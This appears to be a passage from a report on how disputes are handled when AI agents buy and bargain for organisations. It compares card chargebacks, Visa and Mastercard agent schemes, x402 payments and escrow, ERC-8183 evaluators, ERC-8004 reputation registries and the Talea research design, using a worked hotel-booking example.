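ACP can signal in several ways that a person may have to step in. A session's status can be "requires_escalation", "authentication_required" or "pending_approval", and the payment data includes a yes-or-no field for whether the payment needs approval. The company could use that field for anything above $5,000, but the reference does not specify whose approval counts or how the hotel should check it. It also does not provide for pausing the session's expiry time while a manager decides. In OpenAI's version, the customer acts at the end, by clicking "Buy" to complete the session.

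After completion, the hotel reports on the order to a receiver that OpenAI hosts. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Agentic Checkout Webhooks API* defines one event for a new order and another for a change. Canceled is one of the possible order states. An order can also list refunds, each with an amount and a method, either store credit or a reversal of the original payment. If the company expects $4,500 back and the hotel records $4,500 in store credit, the message shows what the hotel did but gives the company no way to object, because the API has no event for opening a dispute. The API names an "adjustments" field without defining it, so other parts of ACP may cover more.

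The hotel has to sign these messages using HMAC, a method in which the sender and the receiver share one secret key. OpenAI can tell that a message came from the hotel because nobody else has the key. But the signature is weak evidence for a bank or a court, because OpenAI could have produced the same one. The private-key signatures in AP2 do not have this problem.

### How a chargeback works

Card networks already have a procedure for disputes, and it predates AI agents by decades. A chargeback reverses a card payment through the banks. Suppose the company pays $6,000 by card, the hotel lets the rooms to the other group, and 40 guests arrive to find no beds. The details vary by network, country and type of claim, but the usual course is this:

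1. **Claim.** The company complains to the bank that issued its card. Visa generally allows 120 days for a service that the seller did not provide, usually counted from the date when the buyer expected it.
2. **Reversal.** The issuing bank checks that the complaint fits one of the network's permitted grounds. It then claims the $6,000 from the hotel's bank, which normally takes the money from the hotel. The company often receives a provisional credit.
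3. **Evidence.** The hotel can accept the loss or contest it with records such as the booking, its cancellation terms and proof that guests checked in. It typically has about 30 days under Visa's rules and 45 under Mastercard's, and its own bank may set an earlier deadline.
4. **Reply.** The issuing bank reviews the evidence and either drops the claim or pursues it.
5. **Decision.** If the banks still disagree, one of them can ask the card network to rule. The losing side bears the disputed amount and usually a fee.

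If the claim succeeds, the hotel bears the loss, or its bank does if the hotel has gone bankrupt. If the claim fails, the company bears the loss. In some fraud cases the issuing bank has to pay, for instance because it confirmed the cardholder's identity at checkout.

This procedure supplies much of what the protocols lack: grounds for a claim, deadlines, someone to decide and a way to collect the money. It also works for a $40 cross-border purchase that nobody would take to court. But a chargeback returns at most what the buyer paid. If the company had to pay $8,500 for other rooms that evening, a full refund would still leave it $2,500 worse off than under the original deal.

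The company also has weaker legal protection than a consumer. In the United States, the Fair Credit Billing Act gives consumers 60 days from the statement to report a billing error on a credit card and requires the bank to investigate. These rules mostly don't cover business credit, so the company relies largely on the network's rules and its contract with its bank.

### What Visa and Mastercard add for agents

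Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help shops tell whether an automated order comes from a customer's agent or a fraudster's bot. An agent that Visa has approved signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. Each signature applies to a particular site and soon expires, so a thief cannot copy it and use it elsewhere. Visa built the protocol on Web Bot Auth, a general method for signing requests from bots, which OpenAI also asks shops to recognise.

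Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and issues payment tokens tied to them, so a bank can see that an agent made the purchase. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard introduced with Google in March 2026, adds a signed record of what the cardholder authorised, much like AP2's mandates. Mastercard also wants agents to buy for businesses. In an example from Fortune (2026), a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy services from web and advertising companies for a campaign.

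These schemes give a bank better evidence of who ordered the hotel rooms and what limits applied to the order. They do not make the hotel keep a quote open, and the evidence does not determine who pays for an agent's mistake.

That question was still open when Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* listed it among the hard problems the companies had left unresolved, and eWeek's *Visa, OpenAI Partnership Could Let ChatGPT Agents Shop for Users* noted that they had not explained how they would handle purchases based on misunderstood instructions. According to Global News, Visa executive Jack Forestell said Visa would apply the same fundamental rules as for any other transaction, asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He added that this might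 change when the answer to both is yes but something else has gone wrong.

ChatGPT Wallet avoids part of the problem because a person approves every purchase. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised. If the agent picks the wrong night and the manager approves it without noticing, the record supports the hotel's side of a dispute, and the company probably bears the loss. The record would support the company if the hotel charged $8,000 after she approved $6,000.

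In future, fewer users may check each purchase. OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, with limits on spending, categories and time. Forestell imagined an agent that, after a thousand approvals, asks the user whether it should stop checking with them. An agent could then book the wrong night within every limit the manager set, and she would see the mistake only afterwards. Visa's two questions do not clearly decide this case, because she authorised the agent but did not intend the purchase, and the hotel did nothing wrong.

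### Where card rules stop

Visa's position amounts to a claim that its existing rules will cover most of what goes wrong. For ordinary purchases by card this is plausible. Bargaining between agents produces other disputes, though, and the rules reach only some of them:

| What happens | Is there a ground for a chargeback? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel charges the card and lets the rooms to others | Yes, it did not provide the service | The hotel, up to the $6,000 it received |
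| The hotel withdraws its $150 quote at 16:00 | No, the company has not paid | The company |
| The company agrees to pay by invoice, and the hotel lets the rooms to others | No, there is no card payment | The company, unless it sues successfully |
| The company gives in to a threat and pays $180 a room | Probably not, it approved the charge and received the rooms | The company |

Suppose the company can only replace the withdrawn offer with rooms that cost $7,000. It has lost $1,000 by relying on the hotel's promise, but it cannot request a chargeback because the hotel never charged it. It has a claim only under contract law, and only if the law where the hotel operates treats the quote as binding.

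Many business deals don't involve a card. ACP's payment data has fields for a purchase order number and for payment terms of 15, 30, 60 or 90 days, so two agents could agree that the company will pay for the rooms a month later. The company can then refuse to pay for rooms it never received, which in one respect protects it better than a chargeback, because it still has the money. The hotel risks providing the rooms without being paid, and neither side can ask a card network to settle a dispute.

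Card rules let the company dispute the charges for its other bookings if it has already paid by card and the hotel carries out its threat to cancel them. The hotel would lose the money and probably pay dispute fees, which makes the threat less credible. But the chargebacks would take weeks and the company needs the rooms now, so it may give in anyway.

The company can also use a chargeback as a threat. Suppose it cancels its event at 17:30, too late for a refund under the hotel's terms, and its agent threatens to claim that the booking was fraudulent unless the hotel returns the $6,000. The claim would be false, and the signed approvals that Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI are introducing would help the hotel defeat it. But contesting a dispute takes time, sellers often pay a fee even when they win, and a seller with too many disputes can lose its ability to accept cards. A hotel might therefore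 return some of the money to avoid the trouble. Irreversible payments would remove this threat, but also the protection that chargebacks give buyers.

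## x402 payments and blockchain escrow

A buyer that pays through x402 cannot take the payment back. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced the protocol in 2025 so that programs could pay for data and services over the web without a card or an account with the seller. Payments are usually in USDC, a digital token that its issuer redeems for US dollars.

### How an x402 payment works

The protocol takes its name from 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required". If the hotel accepted x402, the booking would go as follows:

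1. The company's agent asks the hotel's server to book 40 rooms.
2. The server answers with status code 402 and a list of ways to pay the $6,000.
3. The agent chooses one and signs a payment with its wallet's private key, which the hotel never sees.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
5. The server checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain.
6. The server returns the booking confirmation and a receipt.

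The server can have another company, called a facilitator, check and submit the payment. As Cloudflare explains in its developer guide, the facilitator does not hold the money, so it has nothing to refund if the deal goes wrong.

In the flow Polygon documents, the server collects payment before it delivers. Other implementations do the work first and collect afterwards, so a buyer could empty its wallet in between and leave the seller unpaid. The order matters little for the hotel, because the server delivers only a confirmation and the hotel provides the rooms hours later.

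The transfer is final once the blockchain executes it, which may take only seconds. According to Coinbase, this is true of both the "exact" scheme, which transfers a fixed amount, and "upto", which lets the seller charge any amount up to a signed maximum. A refund is a new payment that the seller chooses to send. If 40 guests arrive and find no beds, the company has to either persuade the hotel to return the money or sue it.

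This is a reasonable arrangement for a $1 article, since a disappointed reader loses a dollar and goes elsewhere. Most payments may be about that small. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured x402 payments to agents in a public registry on Base, a blockchain developed by Coinbase, up to 13 May 2026. The median agent had received $0.70 in total and the mean was $16.74, so a $6,000 booking would be far from typical. These figures count only completed payments to wallets that belonged to a single registered agent, so they leave out unregistered sellers.

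### Signed offers and refunds

x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts* describes an optional extension with which the server signs its payment terms in step 2 and a receipt in step 6. The company could use the signed offer to prove that the hotel asked for $150 a room, though the hotel could still answer the next request with a price of $200. The receipt is weaker evidence, because the server signs it automatically to confirm delivery whenever a request succeeds. The hotel would therefore confirm delivery in the afternoon, before any guest had arrived.

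In March 2026, A1igator proposed adding a scheme to x402 for holding or refunding payments (*Add authCapture scheme specification*, 2026), and the project merged it on 13 May. Under the scheme's text, *Scheme: authCapture*, the money can either stay in escrow until someone releases it or go straight to the seller with the possibility of a refund. In both cases, the "captureAuthorizer" controls the payment. This can be the facilitator or a program, including one with rules for disputes. The scheme therefore allows for a judge, but the parties still have to find one and agree on the rules. A1igator's own project, x402r, offers an arbiter and periods in which buyers can request refunds.

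Escrow is not yet standard across x402. The simplified format in Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme* supports three schemes, but not authCapture. A separate Coinbase service lets a business collect, release or refund an x402 payment before set deadlines. When a deadline passes, Coinbase blocks the corresponding action but does not close the payment, so the business still has to release the money itself.

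Time limits can also make an escrow unsuitable. Fortytwo's escrow for x402 lets its administrator set a limit between 5 minutes and 24 hours, after which anyone can trigger the buyer's refund. The maximum is long enough for a room tonight, but if the company booked a room for next week, it could recover its money before its guests arrived.

A refund also needs a record that other software can read. The IETF draft *x402-refund-receipt* (2026), intended as part of a longer chain of payment receipts, would provide one. It would help the hotel prove that it had returned the $6,000, but it would not oblige anyone to give a refund.

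### Escrow for a job under ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for holding payment while an agent does a job. ERCs are proposed standards for applications on Ethereum and similar blockchains. This one is also called the Agentic Commerce Protocol, but it is unrelated to the OpenAI and Stripe protocol of the same name.

A client pays for the job, a provider does it, and an evaluator judges whether the provider delivered. The job is always in one of six states:

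| State | Meaning | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has put money into escrow | The client can fund or reject the job |
| Funded | The escrow program holds the client's money | The provider can submit work, or the evaluator can reject the job |
| Submitted | The provider claims to have finished | The evaluator can approve or reject the work |
| Completed | The provider has the money, minus any fee | Nobody |
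| Rejected | The client has its money | Nobody |
| Expired | The client has its money back after the deadline | Nobody |

Once the deadline passes, anyone can trigger a refund for a job that is funded or submitted, even if the provider has delivered.

In the hotel case, the company's agent creates a job at 15:00. It names the hotel as provider, picks an evaluator and sets the deadline to noon the next day. The hotel sets the price at $6,000, and the company's agent pays this into escrow. After the guests check in, the hotel submits a hash of its check-in records, and the evaluator decides. Several things can go wrong:

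| What happens | Where the $6,000 goes | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel lets the rooms to the other group for $8,000 | Back to the company, after a rejection or at the deadline | The hotel keeps its extra $2,000 and the company needs other rooms |
| The company calls off its event at 17:30 | Wherever the evaluator decides | The two sides cannot settle it in the program themselves |
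| The hotel provides only 38 rooms | All to one side | The evaluator cannot divide the money |
| The guests stay, but the evaluator does nothing | Back to the company, if anyone requests the refund | The hotel has provided 40 rooms for nothing |
| The hotel submits false records and the evaluator believes them | To the hotel | The company has paid for rooms it did not get |

Escrow protects the company better than an ordinary x402 payment if the hotel breaks its promise. But the hotel has put nothing into escrow, so it pays no penalty for backing out. The company's money may also still be locked in escrow when it has to book other rooms. If those rooms cost $8,500 that evening and the evaluator has not acted, the company needs $14,500 in all, although it will get $6,000 back later.

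The hotel is better protected against the company, which cannot withdraw the money on its own once it has funded the job. But the hotel cannot return the money through the program, even if it is willing to release the company from the deal. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant asked why the client itself could not at least release the payment to the provider, since most jobs end without a dispute.

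### Prices and bids before funding

The hotel can change its price until the company funds the job. Under the draft, when the company's agent pays, it states the price it expects, and the program must reject the payment if the hotel has changed the price. The reference program published with the draft lacks this check. If the hotel raised the price from $6,000 to $7,200 just before the payment, the program would take $7,200, unless the company had set a lower limit on how much the program could withdraw from its wallet.

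Developers can add their own rules by attaching another program, called a hook. In one of the draft's examples, providers sign bids and the client picks a winner. The hook then verifies the winner's signature and stops the client from funding the job at any other price. The software would hold a hotel that bid $6,000 to that price, but the hotel would face no penalty for refusing to provide the rooms. The example needs changes to the reference program, which never calls the hook when the client names the winner.

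### An evaluator with no appeal

ERC-8183 contains "no dispute resolution or arbitration", and the evaluator's decision is final. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily. The company chooses the evaluator when it creates the job and may name itself. A company that did so could let its guests stay the night, then reject the hotel's work and take back the $6,000. A careful hotel would check who the evaluator is before agreeing to the job.

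An independent evaluator may also be biased. The reference program can pay evaluators a fee, but only when they approve the work, so an evaluator that depends on these fees has a reason to favour the hotel. The company could also offer the evaluator a bribe to reject the work.

One proposal in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183* would choose evaluators partly at random and make them put up a deposit that they lose if they judge badly. Its proponent noted that the loss has to exceed the gain from corruption. Here, the company could gain up to $6,000 from a false rejection, so a $500 deposit would not deter an evaluator willing to take a $3,000 bribe. Someone would also have to decide whether the evaluator had judged badly.

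The evaluator may be a program, so the parties can build an appeal into it. It could collect one person's decision, let the losing side appeal to a panel, and only then send the final decision to the escrow program. Another participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* similarly argued for leaving rules about commitments to the evaluator. But the deadline keeps running during an appeal. If the panel has not decided by noon, the company can claim the refund, so it gains from delay. The parties would need a later deadline, and the hotel would have to wait longer for its money.

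### When nobody can undo a mistake

Suppose the evaluator's software misreads the check-in records and rejects the hotel's work at 23:00. The program cannot reopen the job, even if the evaluator, the hotel and the company all agree by midnight that the guests are in their rooms. The company can send the hotel $6,000 voluntarily, but if it refuses, the hotel is in the same position as any other unpaid creditor.

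The rule that causes this problem also protects the hotel in other cases. If the evaluator had correctly approved the work, the company could not get its money back by pressuring the evaluator to reverse the decision. Making decisions final prevents people from overturning correct ones as well as fixing mistakes. x402 has the same tradeoff. A hotel that has received $6,000 does not have to fear losing it to a false claim, but an agent that mistakenly signs a payment of $60,000 has to ask for the excess back. Similarly, an irrevocable program could carry out a threat after its maker had come to regret it.

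Administrators can change some blockchain programs after deployment. The administrator of the ERC-8183 reference program can replace its code and can raise the fees to as much as the entire payment, even on jobs that clients have already funded. These powers could help repair a serious fault, but they require the hotel to trust the administrator as well as the evaluator. A narrower remedy would be to delay each payment so that a second evaluator could block it.

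Courts can also order a party to return money that a program has paid out. But the order binds a person or company, and the party seeking repayment may know only the recipient's blockchain address.

### Identity, reputation and validation under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 tries to make agents behind such addresses easier to recognise and judge. It has been in use on Ethereum since January 2026 and defines three public registries:

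- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes its services.
- The reputation registry stores feedback, consisting of a numerical score and optional labels.
- The validation registry would store independent checks of an agent's work.

The third registry is not yet in general use. Xiong and colleagues found no instance of it operating on the main networks by 13 May 2026. Alchemy, a blockchain services company, reports that the registry's developers withdrew it for rework.

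The company could use the reputation registry to report that the hotel rented its rooms to someone else. It can later revoke the feedback, which removes the score from the registry's average but leaves the record visible. Anyone can attach a reply, so the hotel could show that it had paid a refund. Revocation lets the company correct a mistake, which the evaluator in ERC-8183 cannot do. But the hotel could also pay the company to withdraw an accurate complaint, or the company could demand money to withdraw a false one.

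An earlier version of the standard, which is on Ethereum's website, required clients to get an agent's signed permission before leaving feedback on it. That would have made false reviews harder, but a hotel that expected a bad review could have withheld permission. The current version lets any address rate an agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators.

None of these systems passes all four tests:

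| Test | x402 | ERC-8183 | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding offer | A signed offer is optional evidence of the price | Software holds the client's money, but cannot make the provider perform | Not covered |
| Revocation | The buyer cannot recall an ordinary payment; authCapture allows refunds | The client can leave freely before funding, and afterwards only through the evaluator or the deadline | Reviewers can revoke their feedback |
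| Handoff to a person | The payment steps do not require one | The evaluator may be a person, but the deadline does not pause | Not covered |
| Dispute handling | None for ordinary payments; authCapture can use an outside arbiter | The evaluator decides, without appeal | Complaints and replies, but no ruling |

### Can reputation deter a breach?

The hotel gains $2,000 if it takes the other group's $8,000 and returns the company's $6,000. Reputation will deter it only if it expects to lose more than $2,000 in future business. If it can register again under a new name and buyers treat it like any other newcomer, it loses almost nothing.

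It can also improve its score. Suppose the hotel has ten ratings with an average of 60 and wants an average of 90. ERC-8004 does not limit scores to 100, so a single rating of 390 is enough:

(10 × 60 + 390) / 11 = 90.

If buyers' software ignored ratings above 100, the hotel would need 30 perfect ratings. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of a rating on Base at $0.0027, so all 30 would cost about 8 cents. The hotel cannot rate itself from its own address, but it can do so from new ones. A rival could use the same method to ruin an honest hotel's score.

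Xiong and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, a possible sign of a Sybil attack, in which one person operates many identities. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings left, compared with 15.8% on Ethereum. A shared source does not prove that one person controls the accounts, because a platform might fund accounts for many users. But at least 98.7% of the feedback on each network came without evidence of a payment or a task, which also suggests that the ratings mean little.

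Registration figures are also a poor measure of use. The three networks had 173,473 registered agents by 13 May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that agents rarely rate each other. The registry therefore contains little information about how agents behave when bargaining.

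Buyers could protect themselves by being suspicious of new sellers, for example by using escrow for each newcomer's first ten deals. Sellers would then have a reason to keep an established name, but honest newcomers would face the same precautions. A dishonest seller might also buy an established name, because ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much trust honest agents extend to a group of connected identities. If they are willing to risk a total of $6,000 on a hotel and the identities connected to it, the hotel cannot raise that limit by creating a hundred more identities. Honest agents can therefore limit their losses without determining which identities are fake.

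Feedback could also depend on real payments. Crapis and colleagues recommend recording the outcome of each escrow job in ERC-8004. The hotel could still hire itself through a second address and approve its own work, but it would have to pay any platform fee. At 1%, a fake $6,000 job would cost it $60, far more than a fake rating costs now. It could fake more than 30 such jobs before the fees exceeded the $2,000 it gains from one breach.

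A hotel also has a building, which it cannot replace as easily as a blockchain address. If the company's agent checks that the address belongs to that building's owner, a new registration will not hide the hotel's record. An agent that sells only data or computer code may have no asset that is as hard to replace.

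## Talea, a research design for binding acceptances

A buyer that knows which hotel it is dealing with still needs to know whether the hotel's agent had permission to make the deal, and the hotel needs to know the same about the buyer's agent. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, a preprint published in November 2026, Eberhardt and Habiba of IBM ask what shows that an agent's acceptance is an authorised commitment of its organisation. To study this, they designed and partly built Talea, a system that stores agents' messages as signed records and uses Agent2Agent to run the agents' tasks.

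Suppose a hotel's agent offers rooms with free cancellation, and a compliance service approves the offer for the buyer. The hotel then lowers its price but removes the right to cancel, and the buyer's agent accepts. Every task has finished successfully, but nobody has checked the new terms. The messages also don't show whether the buyer's agent had authority to spend the money, whether the money was still available, or whether the hotel had set the rooms aside.

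### Six requirements

Eberhardt and Habiba set six requirements for deals between agents of different organisations. They compared them with the AT Protocol, which its developers built for social media and which the social network Bluesky uses:

| Requirement | What the AT Protocol provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable identity | A lasting identifier for each account that leads to its current public key | Whether the account holder may bind an organisation |
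| A shared record of who wrote what | Signed collections of records | Keeping old versions, since owners can change or delete records |
| Published formats | Record types that anyone can look up and check against | What the fields mean commercially |
| Replies tied to exact content | References that include a hash of the record | Whether the record is still available |
| Discovery and changing participants | Public profiles and searchable indexes | Whether the indexes are complete, and the order of events across accounts |
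| Control over access and disclosure | Only a choice of which servers to collect records from | Who may read a record, and what an agent may put in one |

By their count, the protocol has mechanisms that support the first five requirements. They wrote them and picked the protocol themselves, so they do not treat the close fit as an independent test.

The sixth matters most in bargaining, because a company cannot reliably take back a record once others have copied it. Eberhardt and Habiba cite a 2024 roadmap to show that the protocol lacks access control, but it has since added an extension called Spaces, which lets an account decide who may read a set of records. The extension entered public beta on 1 December 2026, according to AT Protocol's *The Spaces Public Beta is Now Live*. Spaces could keep a rival hotel from reading an exchange, but AT Protocol's *The Atproto Spaces Alpha is Live*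 (2026) describes it as "access control not confidentiality", since the data is not encrypted and anyone with access can read it. Spaces also does not limit what an agent tells the hotel it is dealing with.

### Tying an acceptance to one version of an offer

A record can keep the same address while its contents change. The AT Protocol therefore has a "strong reference", which pairs the record's address (its URI) with a hash of its contents (its content identifier, or CID). If *o* is an offer, *a* the buyer's acceptance and *c* the seller's confirmation, Talea requires that

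*a*.offer = (URI(*o*), CID(*o*)) and *c*.accept = (URI(*a*), CID(*a*)).

The signatures must also be valid, the three records must concern the same deal, version and parties, and there must be evidence of each side's authority. A compliance check contains the same kind of reference. If the hotel removes the right to cancel, the hash changes, and software can detect that the check covers the earlier version.

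*A Practical System Architecture for Contract Automation* (2024) already required that every acceptance or rejection be traceable to a particular offer. It acknowledged that agents might sometimes accept an offer after a counter-offer had replaced it, but ruled out accepting two offers in the same negotiation. AP2's mandates likewise contain a hash of the seller's checkout, but the hotel must reject a mandate for an old checkout once it has signed a newer one. In Talea, a new offer does not cancel an acceptance of the old one that is already on its way, so the hotel still has to decide on the old version.

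### A booking with one hotel

In the paper's example, an airline needs 300 rooms for stranded passengers, and one hotel can provide 120 of them for a night. The hotel asks for 640 UAE dirhams (AED) a room, the airline offers AED 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of AED 600, or AED 72,000 (about $19,600) for all 120. The two already have a framework agreement that settles how the airline pays and what a confirmation means legally.

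Neither agent can commit its organisation alone. Each organisation runs a gateway, a program that controls the signing keys and has to approve every commitment:

1. The airline's agent asks its gateway to accept the final offer. The gateway checks the agent's authority and the remaining budget.
2. In a single step, the gateway reserves AED 72,000 and stores the acceptance, ready to send.
3. The hotel's gateway checks which offer the acceptance refers to, the airline's evidence of authority and the deadline for the hotel's decision.
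4. If 120 rooms are free, the hotel's gateway allocates them and records a confirmation, again in a single step. Otherwise it records a closure, which rules out confirming that version later.
5. If the hotel confirms, the airline's gateway moves the AED 72,000 from reserved to committed. If the hotel closes the offer, the gateway releases the money.

The budget check in the first step is

*C* + Σ*E*(*r*) + *E*(*o*) ≤ *B*,

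where *B* is the budget, *C* is what the airline has already committed, and the sum covers every reservation *r* that is still waiting for an answer. *E* is the most that a deal could cost, including cancellation charges. If an offer contains a charge with no upper limit, the gateway refuses to let the agent accept it. Because the gateway checks the budget and reserves the money together, two agents cannot spend the same dirhams. This would also stop the faulty agent that uses one AP2 mandate at two hotels, since the second booking would exceed the budget.

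When an agent accepts an offer, the gateway also checks whether the agent still has its authority. If a manager withdraws that authority at 15:00, her agent cannot accept an offer at 15:05. AP2, by contrast, has no procedure for revoking an open mandate.

The hotel has more freedom than the airline. The airline has money tied up from the moment it accepts, but the hotel commits itself only when it confirms. Talea's published procedure lets the hotel close any version it has not yet decided on, without checking whether the deadline has passed. If another group offers more, the hotel can close the airline's version and sell the rooms to that group. Talea therefore does not make the hotel's offer binding, unlike Contract Net, where a bid binds the bidder.

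The money stays reserved even if the deadline passes without an answer, because the hotel may have confirmed at 17:58 in a message that was delayed. If the airline released its AED 72,000 at 18:00, it could spend the money elsewhere while still owing it to the hotel. The gateway therefore keeps the money reserved until it has verified a confirmation or a closure. If it crashes after reserving the money but before sending the acceptance, it later sends the stored acceptance instead of creating a second one. Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge that a missing answer can block progress indefinitely, so a hotel could gain from delaying its answer, as it can in Agent2Agent.

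### When the two sides disagree

Talea assumes that both gateways are honest. An organisation that controls its own gateway can still sign a false statement or refuse to provide the rooms. The gateway also does not check why an agent wants to accept, so a deal made under threat would pass if the agent had the authority and the budget. The records would help the airline prove what the hotel had agreed to, but Talea has no procedure for ruling on a complaint.

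*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes such a procedure for agents that have different principals but work on the same data, such as two engineers' coding agents. A coordinator, a program that all the agents connect to, compares their plans. When plans clash, it issues a report that names the parties and the type and severity of the conflict. Each agent can accept or dispute the report. If the agents cannot settle the conflict, one of them can refer it to an arbiter. The coordinator accepts a ruling only from someone with the authority to make it. If no ruling arrives in time, the coordinator rejects further changes to the disputed item.

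Suppose the airline and the hotel used this procedure for a dispute over 20 of the 120 rooms. While the item was frozen, the hotel could not reassign those rooms in the shared record. The hotel can't recover the income from a room left empty overnight, so a freeze could hurt it more than a quick ruling in the airline's favor, and the airline could threaten to cause a freeze. MPAC also does not specify who must pay compensation.

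The protocol is a draft, and it depends on a coordinator that behaves properly. In one test, two agents disputed overlapping plans, and a third agent, also a language model, decided between them. Qian and colleagues report that coordination made a code review 4.8 times as fast, but they measured this in a single run with three agents that had no money at stake.

### Three competing hotels

The airline still needs 180 rooms, so Eberhardt and Habiba add two hotels and a total budget of AED 200,000:

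| Hotel | Rooms | Price per room | Amount reserved | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | AED 600, after bargaining from 640 | AED 72,000 | AED 128,000 |
| B | 100 | AED 580 | AED 58,000 | AED 70,000 |
| C | 80 | AED 650 | AED 52,000 | AED 18,000 |

Hotel C could raise its price if it learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short. Each hotel therefore has its own channel and sees only its own exchange with the airline. The airline links the three deals in a private signed record that no hotel can read.

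This separation removes most of the benefit a shared record might have offered. Hotel A can verify its own request, offers, acceptance and confirmation, but it could do the same with a signed log of ordinary messages with the airline. Better access control would not change this, because the hotels compete and the airline has a commercial reason to keep its dealings with them separate. Eberhardt and Habiba do not extend the finding to organisations that cooperate on a deal and agree to share its record, such as a buyer, a seller and a compliance service.

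A shared record might still help inside the airline. The next day, an auditor could use the linking record to find out why the airline paid hotel A AED 600 and hotel C AED 650, even if the agent that planned the bookings is no longer running. But the airline could keep the same information without Talea by saving its three message logs and a note that links them.

### Counter-offers and private information

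The airline would split the work between two agents to control what they disclose. A private planner has access to the budget and all the offers, and a separate agent talks to the hotels. A release program between them builds each outgoing message from an approved work order. For the first request, the work order lets the program disclose the airport, the dates and the number of rooms, but not the budget or the other hotels' offers.

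This works as long as the values in the work order do not depend on secrets. Eberhardt and Habiba show how it fails when a work order asks for 20 + *s* rooms, where *s* is a secret, either 0 or 1. Both 20 and 21 are acceptable numbers of rooms, so the order passes every check on its format and range. A recipient that knows the scheme learns *s* from the number.

Counter-offers have the same problem. The airline offers AED 560 to hotel A because hotel B has asked for AED 580. Hotel A does not see B's offer, but it can guess that the airline has an alternative at about that price. A fixed rule, such as always offering 10% less than the opening price, would reveal nothing about hotel B, but the airline would then make no use of the competition that gives it bargaining power. Some leakage may help the two sides reach a deal, as Fearon's account implies, but the airline cannot control how much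 it reveals.

One remedy is to cap how much information each release may reveal, which requires a way to measure it. Another is a sealed-bid tender, in which rules announced in advance determine the price. Talea includes neither. The airline could also have a person set each counter-offer. Talea calls for a handoff to a person when a proposal goes beyond what the airline has approved, but it does not specify how that person should answer.

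*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) defines such answers. A person can approve an agent's draft, reject it, change it, decline to decide or pass it to someone else. If the airline's manager raises the counter-offer from AED 560 to AED 570, the protocol stores a hash of the draft, her change and her reason, and she can sign the decision. Larger decisions can require several people, with a quorum or a veto. An agent can also ask a short question with a deadline and a default answer if nobody replies. The airline could set the default to "do not accept", so that a hotel would gain nothing by rushing the manager.

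CHAP is also a draft, and its designers note that it cannot detect a person who approves without reading. They also have not fully worked out how to keep the stored decisions confidential. A manager's reason for offering AED 570 may well mention hotel B's price, so the airline would have to keep that record from hotel A.

### What Eberhardt and Habiba tested

The working part of Talea is a sandbox with a single operator. Agents publish requests, a program called the bridge forwards them through Agent2Agent, and the answers return to the same conversation. Talea reports, from first-hand observation, that after one restart a weather agent answered a follow-up question using the stored conversation. This shows that a conversation can survive an interruption, but it does not show that a booking can.

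The sandbox does not resolve the paper's opening question. Before publishing under an agent's name, the bridge checks only that it has login details for that name, not that the caller is allowed to use the name. If those details are missing, the bridge may publish a reply from its own account. The gateways, budget reservations and disclosure controls that should prevent such errors exist only as specifications.

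Eberhardt and Habiba tested some of those rules in two small programs. One explored every state that a simplified model of two deals could reach and found no broken rules in three configurations, with 448, 448 and 576 states. When they removed the budget or room check, promises in the model exceeded what was available. When they released the money at the deadline, a confirmed booking could lose its funding. This supports keeping the money reserved during silence, but the model leaves out cryptography, varying prices and the rule that a buyer may not accept an offer it knows is closed.

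The other program tested mandates and disclosures. It rejected all 13 altered mandates. It also paired each of 18 work orders with 48 versions of the private information, and in all 864 cases the message depended only on the work order. It did not test whether a hostile message could manipulate an agent, or how much private information an agent leaks over several rounds of bargaining.

None of this measures whether Talea works better than well-equipped bilateral exchange, and Eberhardt and Habiba do not claim that it does. They also point out that the familiar reservation rules may account for most of Talea's effect. Those rules do not need a shared record, so developers could add them to other protocols.

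### The proposed experiment

The remaining hypothesis is that a shared record would help people and programs within one organisation who join after a decision or recover from an interruption. They could find out more quickly and completely what the organisation agreed to. To test this, Eberhardt and Habiba would compare Talea with signed messages sent directly between the parties. Both versions would use the same agents, gateways, budgets and disclosure rules, and both would keep a record that links related deals. Otherwise Talea might do better only because the other version lacked a feature.

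The test cases would range from a simple deal between two parties to the three-hotel case, and would include auditors who arrive late and organisations that share a record willingly. The researchers would interrupt the systems at awkward moments, such as after the hotel has confirmed but before the airline knows. They would then measure two things:

- **Coverage:** the share of the records needed to explain a decision that an authorised participant can find and verify. An auditor who needs ten records and can verify eight would score 80%.
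- **Recovery time:** how long a participant takes to establish the correct outcome after a restart or a query.

They would also count duplicate bookings and unresolved deals, record the costs, and decide in advance how large a benefit would justify them. The experiment could show whether an airline recovers faster from a lost confirmation. It would not test whether agents that use Talea make fewer threats or reach more deals, because both versions would use the same agents and the measurements would start after a decision had been made.

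## Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other

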